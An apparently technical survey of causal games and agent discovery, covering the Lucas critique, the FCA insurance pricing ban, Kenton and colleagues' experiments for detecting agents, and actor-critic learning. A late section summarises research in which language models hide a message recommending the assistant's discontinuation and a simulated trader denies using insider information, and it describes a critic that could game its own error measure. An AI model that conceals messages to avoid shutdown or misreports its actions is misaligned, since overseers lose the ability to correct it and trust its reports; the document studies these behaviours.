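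One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose that a credit in force this year continues next year with probability p, and that if there is no credit this year, one appears next year with probability q. Let r be the cost of capital and δ the yearly rate of depreciation. When the credit comes on, the amount of equipment firms want to own rises in proportion to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

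If firms believe that the credit is almost never offered but is permanent once it appears, p is 1 and q is 0, and the expression reduces to r + δ, which is 0.29 with Lucas's values of 0.14 and 0.15. If the credit lasts for one year and then stays off for five years on average, p is 0 and q is 0.2, and the expression is 1.31. The temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one because firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas expects the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms take time to adjust. An influential study by Hall and Jorgenson had treated every credit as permanent. In a causal game, this is equivalent to giving investment the right parent but keeping its response fixed when the credit policy changes.

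A common reply is that many behavioural rules are stable in practice. Lucas partly agrees. He expects people to adapt slowly in most cases, and he thinks the critique rarely matters for short-term forecasts, which economists keep accurate by re-estimating their models as new data arrive. Keynesian economists tested whether policy changes had shifted behaviour in the 1970s, and disputed that the critique explained the decade's combination of high inflation and unemployment.

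Lucas still rejects slow adaptation as a reason to trust the old models. Some policies change behaviour at once, such as an income-tax surcharge that everybody knows is temporary. Policy-makers should also count the effects of slow changes, even if those effects arrive after the forecast ends.

In the insurance game, the customer follows the same rule before and after the ban: compare the two quotes, add the cost of switching and take the cheaper option. The rule is stable because the customer sees everything that affects their own utility before choosing, so it doesn't matter how the insurers set their prices. A modeller can therefore draw D3 as a chance node with this rule, provided that the prices are among its parents. Past data may not be enough to estimate the rule, though, since nobody faced a choice between £288 and £250 before the ban. A modeller who leaves out the prices and records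 only how often customers renew will get a rate that changes with the ban.

Lucas is also less confident than Hammond and colleagues that a secret change leaves decision rules as they were. He considers policies that continue for years. People notice such policies gradually and may at first mistake them for noise, and during that period neither the old rule nor the new one predicts their behaviour well. He concludes that policy-makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence."

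### What the insurers did

British insurers had plenty of warning of the ban. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*, the regulator published its proposals for consultation in September 2020 and the final rules in May 2021, more than seven months before the ban took effect.

The FCA expected insurers to withdraw their cheapest introductory deals, and it accepted that people who switched regularly might lose out. But it expected average prices to fall as insurers competed harder on long-term value. It forecast that customers would save £4.2 billion over ten years, £2.5 billion of it on motor insurance and the remaining £1.7 billion on home insurance. It set out its reasoning in "causal chains", which Hammond and colleagues describe as heuristic diagrams rather than formal causal models.

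Four of the FCA's own economists later evaluated the ban and the measures that came with it, such as easier cancellation of automatic renewal. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, used policy records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering about a tenth of each firm's customers from 2019 to early 2024. The average prices were:

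| | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between prices for new and existing customers fell by almost half, from £95 to £49. New customers paid £46 more, while renewal prices hardly moved in cash terms. A forecast that kept the price for new customers fixed would have predicted that renewal prices would fall to close the gap. In motor insurance the gap grew, which Chan and colleagues regard as a success. New motor customers are riskier to insure, and before the ban existing customers had paid almost as much despite their lower risk.

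These averages do not show what the ban caused, because inflation was pushing up the cost of claims over the same period. The ban applied to all insurers, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so Chan and colleagues compared policies by their degree of exposure to it. They sorted policies into groups with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, they estimated how much the profit margin before the ban rose with each year a customer stayed. They then used continuous difference-in-differences to test whether prices changed differently in groups where this rise had been steep.

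For motor insurance, they estimate that the reforms lowered prices by £6.63 per policy on average. Over ten years this saves customers about £1.6 billion, with a range from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The forecast of £2.5 billion is well above the central estimate but within the range. For home insurance they find no statistically significant effect and do not estimate the savings. They stress that this is not evidence that home customers are worse off, since their method may have missed a small effect.

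Insurers adapted in the direction the FCA had forecast, by giving up cheap introductory prices, but the predicted savings are only partly visible. The result for home insurance does not confirm the loss in Hammond and colleagues' model either.

The evaluation's method also has difficulty with insurers who respond to one another. Suppose an insurer that had never raised prices for loyal customers raised its price for new ones because its rivals had done so. The ban would have caused that increase, but a comparison between more and less exposed groups would subtract it as part of the general trend. The £6.63 is therefore best read as an estimate of how much more prices fell where exposure was high. It equals the ban's whole effect only if the least exposed insurers did not react to the others.

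### When only some agents know

The ban was public, but one insurer may learn of other changes before the other does. Suppose the old pricing rules are still in force and a new website makes switching free for savvy customers. Only the second insurer knows about the website. The first keeps quoting £244 to its own customers and £206 to its rival's (the numbers are my own), so it is correct to draw its decision as a chance node with its old decision rule.

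The second insurer will change its prices. It can now win the first insurer's savvy customers with a quote of £243. Its own savvy customers can leave for £206 at no cost, so it gives up on them and charges £296, the most its inert customers will pay. The average price in the market is then about £238. A modeller who drew both insurers as chance nodes would expect every savvy customer to switch and pay £206, for an average of about £217.

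Fox's method of solving a game in stages handles cases like this one. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, give the general theory, in which each agent may know about any subset of the changes. They build every intervention from four primitive ones:

1. Replace the distribution of an original variable, possibly with new parents.
2. Replace a mechanism or, for a decision, its rationality relation.
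3. Add a variable.
4. Remove a variable.

The insurance ban is an example of the second kind because it changes which rules the insurers may adopt. Free switching is another example because it changes the parameters of the customer's utility.

Mishra and colleagues prove that this list is sound and complete. Soundness means that each primitive is a causal intervention, one that turns the set of distributions a game allows into another such set. Completeness means that combinations of primitives can reproduce any intervention. To prove completeness, they add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and attach the new rationality relations. The proof does not show how to find a simple combination.

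The order of the steps matters because a variable set twice keeps the second value. Mishra and colleagues use the order to represent what each agent knows. They show that the primitives can always form a sequence in which, for every agent, the game at some point is exactly as that agent believes it to be. If two agents know of different changes, the sequence may have to undo one change before making the next. The modeller then solves the game in stages at these points, as Fox does.

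Their worked example uses the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each cooperate or defect, and their payoffs are years in jail with a minus sign, Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Both defect in the only equilibrium, for a total of four years. Now suppose that Alice alone hears that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game as she sees it, mutual cooperation is a second equilibrium. Mishra and colleagues give two sequences that produce this situation:

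- **The reward is real and Bob doesn't know.** Solve the original game and fix Bob's rule, then add the reward and let Alice choose.
- **The reward is a lie told to Alice.** Add the reward, solve the game and fix Alice's rule, then remove the reward and let Bob choose.

According to the paper, the result is the same either way. Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and Bob defects, so the apparent reward for cooperation has increased the expected total time in jail to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years.

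The second sequence gives this result, but the first does not if the modeller follows the procedure, because Bob's rule is already fixed at defecting when Alice chooses. Her best response is to defect too, and the total stays at four years. The sequences differ in what Alice assumes about Bob. In the first, she responds to what he will actually do, as if she knew that he had not heard of the reward, so his choice is in effect a chance node for her. In the second, she expects him to respond to the reward as she does. To predict what Alice will do, a modeller therefore has to know both whether Bob has heard of the reward and whether she thinks he has.

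## Experiments that tell a decision from a chance variable

The modeller knew who was choosing in the parking, hiring and insurance examples, but has to find this out when a system is unfamiliar. Kenton and colleagues propose testing a variable by changing how the world responds to it, letting any agent involved learn of the change, and checking whether the variable's own distribution also changes. They accordingly define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

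### The mouse and the rock

Let p be the probability that the mouse on the ice ends up on the side it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left gets it with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Going right is therefore better by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the difference is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4. Moving the cheese to the left (q = 0.1) changes it to −0.4. These numbers are my own.

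A rule that does not change in one experiment may still be a decision rule, so the experimenter has to choose the change carefully. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds with probability 0.55, against 0.45 for going left, so the mouse keeps its rule and the experiment does not detect the decision. If the ice is so slippery that p = 0.5, both directions succeed equally often, and even moving the cheese to the other side gives the mouse no reason to change its rule.

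Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any plug that a plumber could have chosen, so nobody could tell from the flow alone that it got there by accident. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier defined an agent as a system whose behaviour can be compressed by describing it with an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may class the rock as an agent. The definition also works poorly for the mouse, because the description of a choice between left and right is already too short for an objective to compress.

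### Drawing the graph

The procedure starts with a list of variables and a mechanism node for each. The mouse example has variables D, X and U, with mechanism nodes Π_D, Θ_X and Θ_U. (Π_D is the notation for a decision rule, though the experimenter doesn't yet know that it is one.) The experimenter picks two of the six nodes, holds the other four at fixed settings, changes the first of the pair and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does under any settings of the other four, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. Testing all 30 ordered pairs produces the mechanised graph for the mouse example, including the mechanism edges Θ_X → Π_D and Θ_U → Π_D.

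Holding everything else fixed separates direct effects from indirect ones. On the parking street, doubling the fine halved the patrols only because it changed the driver's rule. An experimenter can confirm this by keeping the share of unpaid cars at one half and telling the warden (own numbers). She then gains 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2 on average from a patrol, whether the fine is 20 or 40, so she patrols in both cases.

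### Terminal mechanism edges

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the placement of the cheese. To find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter cuts variables off from their children, and does so openly so that the mouse can take it into account. A mechanism edge from W to V is terminal if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W has no influence on its children.
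- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when V has no influence on its children.

To cut X off from U, the experimenter decides by coin toss whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so its rule stops responding to the ice. The mouse's position mattered only as a way to get cheese, so Θ_X → Π_D is not terminal. U has no children to cut off. To cut D off from X, the experimenter puts the mouse on a square by coin toss, whichever way it tried to go. The mouse can no longer influence whether it gets the cheese, so its rule stops responding to where the cheese is placed, and Θ_U → Π_D is terminal.

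Cutting D off from X rules out things that respond without a purpose. Suppose the clockwork toy takes the mouse's place, and the box that dispenses the cheese is so heavy that it tilts the floor, so the toy usually rolls towards it (own example). If the experimenter moves the box to the left, the toy goes left, just as the mouse would. But the toy still rolls towards the box when a coin toss decides its final square.

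| | Mouse and ice | Mouse and cheese | Toy and cheese box |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's mechanism responds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Still responds when the other variable has no influence on its children | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stops responding when D has no influence on X | Yes | Yes | No |
| Terminal edge | No | Yes | No |

The experimenter can now label a variable as a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through other mechanisms. The mouse is one agent with decision D and utility U. On the parking street, one terminal edge runs from the driver's payoffs to the driver's rule and another from the warden's payoffs to the warden's rule, so there are two agents. Kenton and colleagues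 also find two agents when they apply the procedure to an actor and a critic in reinforcement learning.

The toy's D is labelled a chance variable, but a modeller who kept its old distribution after moving the box would make a wrong prediction. The diagram with labelled nodes omits mechanism edges unrelated to an agent's goals, so a modeller still needs the mechanised graph to predict the effect of a change.

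### Five assumptions and a theorem

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under five assumptions.

1. **Agents are separate.** Draw an arrow from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it influences without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the resulting graph must be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
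2. **Agents choose well.** Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent makes the best choice in every situation it could face.
3. **Ties don't cause switches.** An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, so it never changes its rule without a reason.
4. **Only decisions respond for a purpose.** No terminal edge runs into the mechanism of a chance or utility variable.
5. **The experimenter has full control.** For any variable, the experimenter can impose any deterministic dependence on its parents, and the agents can learn of it.

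The theorem states that if the real system is a game that meets these assumptions, the procedure recovers its graph, including the arrows, the node types and which agent each decision and utility belongs to. To see why it finds every decision, suppose a decision has two options, 0 and 1, and a path leads from it to one of the agent's utilities. The experimenter sets each variable on the path equal to the one before it, and stops all other variables from depending on the decision. The utility now equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1. The experimenter then changes the last link so that the utility is 1 when the decision is 0, and the agent switches to 0. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its children, all decision rules are equally good and the agent stops switching, so the edge is terminal.

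The last step needs the assumption about ties, because a mouse with no influence over its position might still turn towards the cheese out of habit. The experimenter would see this purposeless response, reject the terminal edge and misclassify a real decision as a chance variable. The procedure can therefore miss agents that are fickle or act out of habit.

The theorem applies to systems that already meet its assumptions, and doesn't show that any animal, firm or machine meets them. It also assumes that the result of every possible experiment is known exactly, so it gives no guidance on how many trials an experimenter needs or how to treat noisy data. The paper reports no laboratory tests, although its summary for general readers, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), announces "an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data". The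 paper works through its examples by reasoning about systems whose equations the reader already knows, and its conclusion claims only that the experiments are possible in principle.

Thought experiments of this kind are still useful. A modeller who wants to draw the warden as a chance node has to say what the warden would do if half the drivers didn't pay, if catching an offender earned her nothing, or if her patrols had no effect on anyone. If the modeller would expect the warden to act differently in these cases, that is a reason to draw a decision node.

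### A human and a robot with one goal

Kenton and colleagues consider their other assumptions fairly benign, but give two examples that violate the first. In one, an agent's utility is not downstream of its own decision. The other is the assistance game (formerly cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), in which a human and a robot take turns acting and both want to satisfy the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot has to infer them from the human's actions.

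The game has one utility node, which both players share. Terminal edges run from its mechanism to all four decision rules, two for the human and two for the robot, so the procedure puts everything in a single group and reports one agent. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct and that the error arises only when the procedure groups the decisions.

A smaller version shows why the error matters (own example). A person wants either tea or coffee and puts out a red cup or a blue one. A robot sees the cup and makes a drink, and both get a utility of 1 if it is the drink the person wants. If the person uses red for tea, the robot should make tea when it sees red. If the person then swaps the colours without telling the robot, every drink is wrong. A diagram that treats the person and the robot as a single agent cannot represent a change that only the person knows about.

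Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall could repair the grouping step, but they leave the details to future work. A game has sufficient recall if the mechanism edges between each agent's own decision rules never form a cycle. The person's best use of the cups depends on how the robot reads them, and the robot's best reading depends on how the person uses them, so these two rules form a cycle and could not belong to a single agent with sufficient recall. A single agent who remembered wanting tea would make tea whatever the cup.

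This repair would not separate every pair. If the robot also knew which drink the person wanted, it could ignore the cup, and its best rule would no longer depend on the person's rule. The cycle would disappear, and there would be no reason under this condition to treat the person and the robot as two agents.

### Thermostats and trained policies

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, although many people would say that it pursues the goal of keeping a room at a set temperature. In their example, somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room when switched on. The existing thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room was too cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the device, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

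They likewise conclude that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the agent is the training process, and the learned policy is generally not an agent. Training adjusts a policy until it earns a high reward, and the policy is then frozen. If its actions later start to have different effects, the frozen policy keeps responding to each situation as before, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

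A natural objection is that this makes agents too easy to find. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and even the rock results from a decision if a plumber chose it to fit the pipe. Kenton and colleagues accept much of this, and consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

Whether to model a system as a decision or a chance variable depends on whether the process that created it can still respond to the change under study. Someone predicting next week's heating bill in a house with a new heater can draw the thermostat as a chance node with its existing rule. Someone predicting which thermostats will be on sale five years after a ban on gas boilers should draw a decision, because the manufacturers will know about the ban when they design those thermostats. The ban is a post-policy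 intervention for a thermostat already on the wall, but a pre-policy intervention for the manufacturers.

### How the choice of variables changes the labels

Kenton and colleagues illustrate how the labels depend on the chosen variables with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds the thermometer from it (T), and the readings are either correct or not (C). Three modellers who include different variables get different labels from the same procedure:

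| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | B | C |
| T and C | T | C |
| B and T | B | T |

When the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism of T describes how the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the designer's wishes. When the model leaves the blueprint out, the mechanism of T is the probability of each kind of thermometer, which does depend on them. Θ_T would refer to different things in the two models, so the labels do not contradict each other.

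Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals, and adapts its outputs to pursue them. They argue that an observer can judge each of these properties only relative to a frame of prior commitments, and they cite Kenton and colleagues for the claim about the origin of actions. They point out that an observer could credit even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees with the goal of doing so. Similarly, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which goals are meaningful. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

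A modeller with a particular question has much less freedom to choose a frame than Abel and colleagues imply by calling the choice arbitrary. A modeller who wants to know what happens if the workshop misreads blueprints has to include both the blueprint and the thermometer. Different models also give the same answers to the questions they share. If the designer learns that temperature will be measured on a different scale, both modellers who included C expect a different thermometer.

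Abel and colleagues also argue that a policy can count as adaptive because its outputs vary with its inputs, or as non-adaptive because it always gives the same output for the same input. Under the definition that Kenton and colleagues use, only a change in the decision rule counts as adaptation. A mouse that smells the cheese and turns towards it follows one rule throughout. It adapts if it starts turning away from the smell once the ice reverses its direction.

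### Whether anyone can intervene on a mechanism

The procedure requires the experimenter to measure and set mechanisms, but an observer can see only the choices a decision rule produces, not the rule itself. One could therefore object that the modeller has made up the mechanism nodes and that nobody can run experiments on them.

Kenton and colleagues show how mechanism nodes can arise from ordinary variables when a situation repeats. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks an option X, such as one of several slot machines, and receives a reward U. Its rule in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, so changing the machines' odds in the first round changes the first reward, which changes the second rule. If a modeller leaves the first choice and reward out of the graph, the graph has a direct edge from the first round's odds to the second round's rule. The modeller then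 merges the two rounds, applying any change in the odds to both and measuring the rule in the second. This gives the mechanism edge Θ_U → Π_X, which represents learning from rewards in this example.

This also lets the experimenter measure the rule by counting the algorithm's choices over many rounds once it has stopped learning. A perfectly precise measurement would take infinitely many rounds. To change a mechanism, the experimenter alters every round, as with the mouse's ice.

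The method is harder to apply to people. A driver may change a long-standing habit after one fine, or after a friend mentions that the warden is on holiday. An ordinary variable would then affect a decision rule within a single round. The formalism excludes arrows from ordinary variables to decision rules, and the procedure reports an error if it finds one. Some decisions also cannot be repeated. British insurers faced the pricing ban once, and nobody could rerun the market with the other insurer's prices held fixed.

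One advantage of people and language models as subjects is that an experimenter can describe a change to them in words.

### Telling a language model that the consequences have changed

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. The argument about frozen policies therefore implies that a trained model should not count as an agent without its training process. But a user can describe the consequences of each option in the prompt, and the model processes that description before it answers. An experimenter can change the described consequences by rewriting a sentence, without retraining the model.

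Simple games provide some evidence that models respond to such changes. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with human players on all 144 games in which two players have two options each. GPT-OSS, a model trained to reason before answering, chose each game's canonical action almost every time. Other models chose it less often as games became more complex, with a correlation of about −0.4, much like the human players. But after controlling for how strongly the payoffs favoured that action, only Llama showed a clear decline. This suggests that the size of the incentive explains much of the decline in the others.

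Models can also adapt to results they see during a session. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) uses the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks and must learn which ones pay. All five models outscored the human participants, by between 1.1 and 2.5 standard deviations. The record of earlier draws plays the same part as the first round does for the bandit algorithm, although the models' weights never change.

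A language model may play a famous game well only because it has seen the answer in its training data. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a test for this that changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer no longer earns the most points. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of some points, and normally both get nothing if the other player refuses. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for refusing. A responder who follows the payoffs should accept an offer of 37 in the ordinary game and refuse it in the altered one. The test classifies each model as following the payoffs, giving the familiar answer, or mixed. This resembles the experiment with the mouse, since only the mechanism of the utility changes.

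Outside games, the evidence for adaptation is weaker. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a fitted ranking predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Each prompt had two versions, which differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low.

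Judges who could not see the prompts preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. A direct appeal for effort improved the results in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to write better. In the terms of the procedure, varying Θ_U produced no detectable change in the quality of the writing. The quality was therefore not a decision aimed at these outcomes, even though the same models had ranked them consistently when asked.

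Another result looks more like a response to consequences. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, and these entries beat a version with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. However, Zhou and Ackerman compared a prompt that mentions harm with one that doesn't, so the mention alone may have caused the drop. The test that cuts a variable off from its children would help distinguish these explanations. If the sponsor funded the harmful cause whoever won, a model that wrote badly to prevent the harm would have no reason to continue.

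In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind on 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied twelve features, including whether the forbidden action would achieve its intended outcome. If a model misbehaves to bring about an outcome, it should misbehave less when doing so achieves nothing. Changing whether the action would work had only small effects. Instructions to pursue a goal, and conflicts between the model's goal and people's goals, had much larger effects.

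Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences drive the misbehaviour less strongly than the more conspicuous parts of the story do. But they don't know whether the models believed what the prompts implied about the action's effects. The cues about those effects were also subtle, whereas some prompts discussed threats and conflicts over several paragraphs. The mouse experiment likewise requires the mouse to notice that the cheese has moved, since otherwise it will not change its rule.

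False statements by models raise a similar problem. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) considers a simulated trader that may use inside information and must then report whether it did. The trader protects its gains by denying a real trade, but gains nothing by admitting to one that never happened. A model equally prone to both falsehoods is merely inaccurate, while one that favours only the profitable falsehood gives evidence that the advantage affects what it reports. Shkolnikov adds that the goal may belong to the role described in the prompt, so this evidence does not show that the model had a goal of its own.

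Models also change their behaviour when they have no reason to. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes an experiment that multiplies every payoff in a repeated game by the same number. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so an agent that maximises expected points should play as before. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that most models' play moved further from the textbook strategies as the stakes rose, although GPT's stayed fairly steady. If the points represent utility, this violates the assumption about ties and switches. If a model responded to the stakes even when its choices had no effect, an experimenter would reject the terminal edge and could therefore miss a real decision.

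These findings conflict less with the 2022 claim about frozen policies than they may seem to, because a modeller can draw the same language model in two ways. If the graph includes the prompt as a node with an arrow into the model's answer, the frozen weights are a fixed rule from prompts to answers, and a chance node is correct. If the graph leaves the prompt out, a new description of the payoffs is a change to Θ_U that the model receives as input, and its answers may change as a decision would. Similarly, a fixed rule was safe for the insurance customer as long as the prices were among the parents of the customer's choice.

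Nobody can record a model's answers to every possible prompt. It would be simpler to assume that the model picks whatever the prompt describes as best. This may be reasonable for small games with the payoffs written out, but the experiments so far give little support for it when it comes to the quality of an essay or a choice to hide a message. Both drawings also depend on what the prompt contains. If the council doubles the parking fine and nobody updates the prompt, a model that advises drivers will keep giving the advice that suited the old fine.

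## An actor and a critic in reinforcement learning

In many systems that learn from rewards, one part depends on another, much as the language model that advises drivers depends on whoever updates its prompt. In an actor-critic system, a standard design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the reward of each action and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor takes one action, one reward follows, and the actor learns about rewards only through the critic. If a modeller draws the actor's choice as a chance node, the diagram misrepresents what the system is trying to influence.

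### Two decisions and two utilities

The critic's decision, Q, is a list with one estimate for each action. The actor's decision is the action, A, which affects the state of the environment, S, which determines the reward, R. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is minus the squared error of that estimate:

W = −(R − Y)²

W is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when the estimate is exactly right.

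```
Decision nodes:   Q (critic)     A (actor)
Chance nodes:     S     R
Utility nodes:    W (critic)     Y (actor)
Edges:            A → S → R → W     A → Y     Q → Y → W
```

The reward is a chance node because neither the actor nor the critic has it as a utility. There is no arrow from Q to A because the actor does not look up the critic's estimates before each action. Instead, the actor's decision rule adjusts to the critic's rule during training. A mechanism edge, which an ordinary influence diagram leaves out, represents this dependence.

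### Instrumental control incentives

To ask what an agent is trying to influence, a modeller needs a definition. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive for an agent with a single decision D. The agent has one on a variable X, given what it has observed, pa, if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

Here X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d, and U(X_d) is the agent's utility when X takes that value and the agent's actual choice determines everything else. In other words, would the agent's decision matter if it could influence only X?

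The mouse on the ice has an instrumental control incentive on its position. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.7, but if the mouse still went right and ended up where going left would have taken it, the probability would fall to 0.3. The mouse has no such incentive on the tracks it leaves in the frost (own example), even though its best policy affects them, because the tracks don't affect whether it gets the cheese.

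Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to one of the agent's utilities. "Admits" means the incentive exists for at least some distributions that fit the graph. If the ice makes the mouse slip half the time, the path through its position remains but the incentive disappears. The criterion is therefore most useful for ruling incentives out, and it does not measure their strength.

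An incentive also differs from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from control over the variable.

### The actor as a chance node

Suppose a modeller draws A as a chance node, with the frequencies of past actions as its distribution. Q is then the only decision and W the only utility. The only directed path from Q to W is Q → Y → W, which doesn't pass through the state S or the reward R, so by the criterion the system has no instrumental control incentive on either. If S were the price of a share that the system trades (my example), the diagram would imply that the system has no incentive to move the price.

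That is clearly wrong, since training makes the system take actions that lead to high rewards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the problem privately in 2019 as a doubt about incentive analysis in general. He argued that the single-agent diagram looks like a reasonable way to draw an actor-critic system, and that nothing in the method reveals the error.

Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is at fault. A modeller who first ran the experiments they propose for finding agents would label A as a decision and Y as its utility. The correct graph has two agents, so the single-agent criterion does not apply to it and cannot give a false answer.

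The reply explains the error but concedes a good deal to Christiano. Everitt and colleagues had hoped that designers would often know the causal relationships, because these follow from how they built the agent and its objective. The designer of an actor-critic system does know them, and every arrow in the faulty diagram is correct, but the designer can still draw the wrong kind of node. Once the modeller corrects the node, the method no longer gives an answer about the state and the reward.

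Applying the criterion to each agent in turn does not help either. The actor's only path to its own utility is A → Y, and the critic's is still Q → Y → W. Neither agent alone has an instrumental control incentive on the reward, although the two together clearly pursue it.

Another possible repair is to keep A as a chance node and add an arrow Q → A, with the fixed rule that the actor takes the highest-rated action. This creates the path Q → A → S → R → W, so the criterion now admits incentives on the state and the reward. But it does so for the wrong reason, because a critic that could steer the actor would have an incentive to make rewards predictable, whether or not they were high. Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability and another always gives 1 (the numbers are this report's own). The best estimate for the risky action is 1.5, with an average squared error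 of 2.25. The critic could avoid all error by rating the risky action at 0 and the safe one at 1, because the actor would then take the safe action. The average reward would be 1 instead of 1.5. Ordinary training does not produce this behaviour, because it fits the critic's estimates to the rewards that arrive and ignores the estimates' effect on the actor.

### An example with two buttons

In a small example, the actor can press a red button for a reward of 1 or a green button for a reward of 0. The critic learns the reward estimates (1, 0), with red first, and the actor presses red. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the rewards or the critic.

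| | Critic's estimates | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | (1, 0) | Red |
| Rewards swapped, both parts learn | (0, 1) | Green |
| Rewards swapped, critic's rule held fixed | (1, 0) | Red |
| Original rewards, estimates swapped by hand | (0, 1) | Green |

When the experimenter swaps the rewards but holds the critic fixed, the actor keeps pressing red even though red now gives no reward, so there is no mechanism edge from Θ_R to Π_A. The actor does respond when the experimenter swaps the critic's estimates directly, so there is an edge Π_Q → Π_A. To test for an edge from Θ_R to Π_Q, the experimenter keeps the actor pressing red and swaps the rewards. The critic's estimate for red falls from 1 to 0, so this edge exists too. The reward therefore influences the actor only through the critic, along Θ_R → Π_Q → Π_A.

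The graphical test for strategic relevance gives the full list of edges into the two rules:

```
Into the actor's rule, Π_A:     Π_Q     Θ_Y (terminal)
Into the critic's rule, Π_Q:    Π_A     Θ_S     Θ_R     Θ_Y     Θ_W (terminal)
```

The state works in the same way as the reward. Rewiring the buttons would change the critic's estimates directly, and the actor's choice only through those estimates. Kenton and colleagues point out that Θ_S → Π_Q is not terminal, because the critic stops responding to the state's mechanism when the state no longer affects the reward. Each rule has one terminal edge, and the two edges come from different utilities, so the procedure finds two agents.

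After the swap, once the actor and critic have both learned, the actor presses green and the reward is 1 again. A modeller who draws the actor as a chance node wrongly predicts that it will keep pressing red and that the reward will fall to 0.

### A bad equilibrium and how exploration removes it

The edges Π_Q → Π_A and Π_A → Π_Q form a cycle, and the game has more than one equilibrium. With the original rewards, suppose the critic estimates −1 for red and 0 for green, and the actor always presses green. The actor has no reason to switch, because it expects less from red. The critic's estimate for green is right and the actor never presses red, so the critic's utility is 0, the highest possible. Neither can gain by changing alone, but the system earns 0 when it could earn 1. Any estimate for red below 0 would sustain the same outcome.

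Kenton and colleagues assume that agents choose well in every situation, including those that never arise, but this doesn't exclude the outcome here. Neither part observes anything before it decides, so there are no unused situations in which its rule could choose badly. They also assume that the mechanisms have a unique solution, which isn't true of the two-button game unless the modeller adds something to the game.

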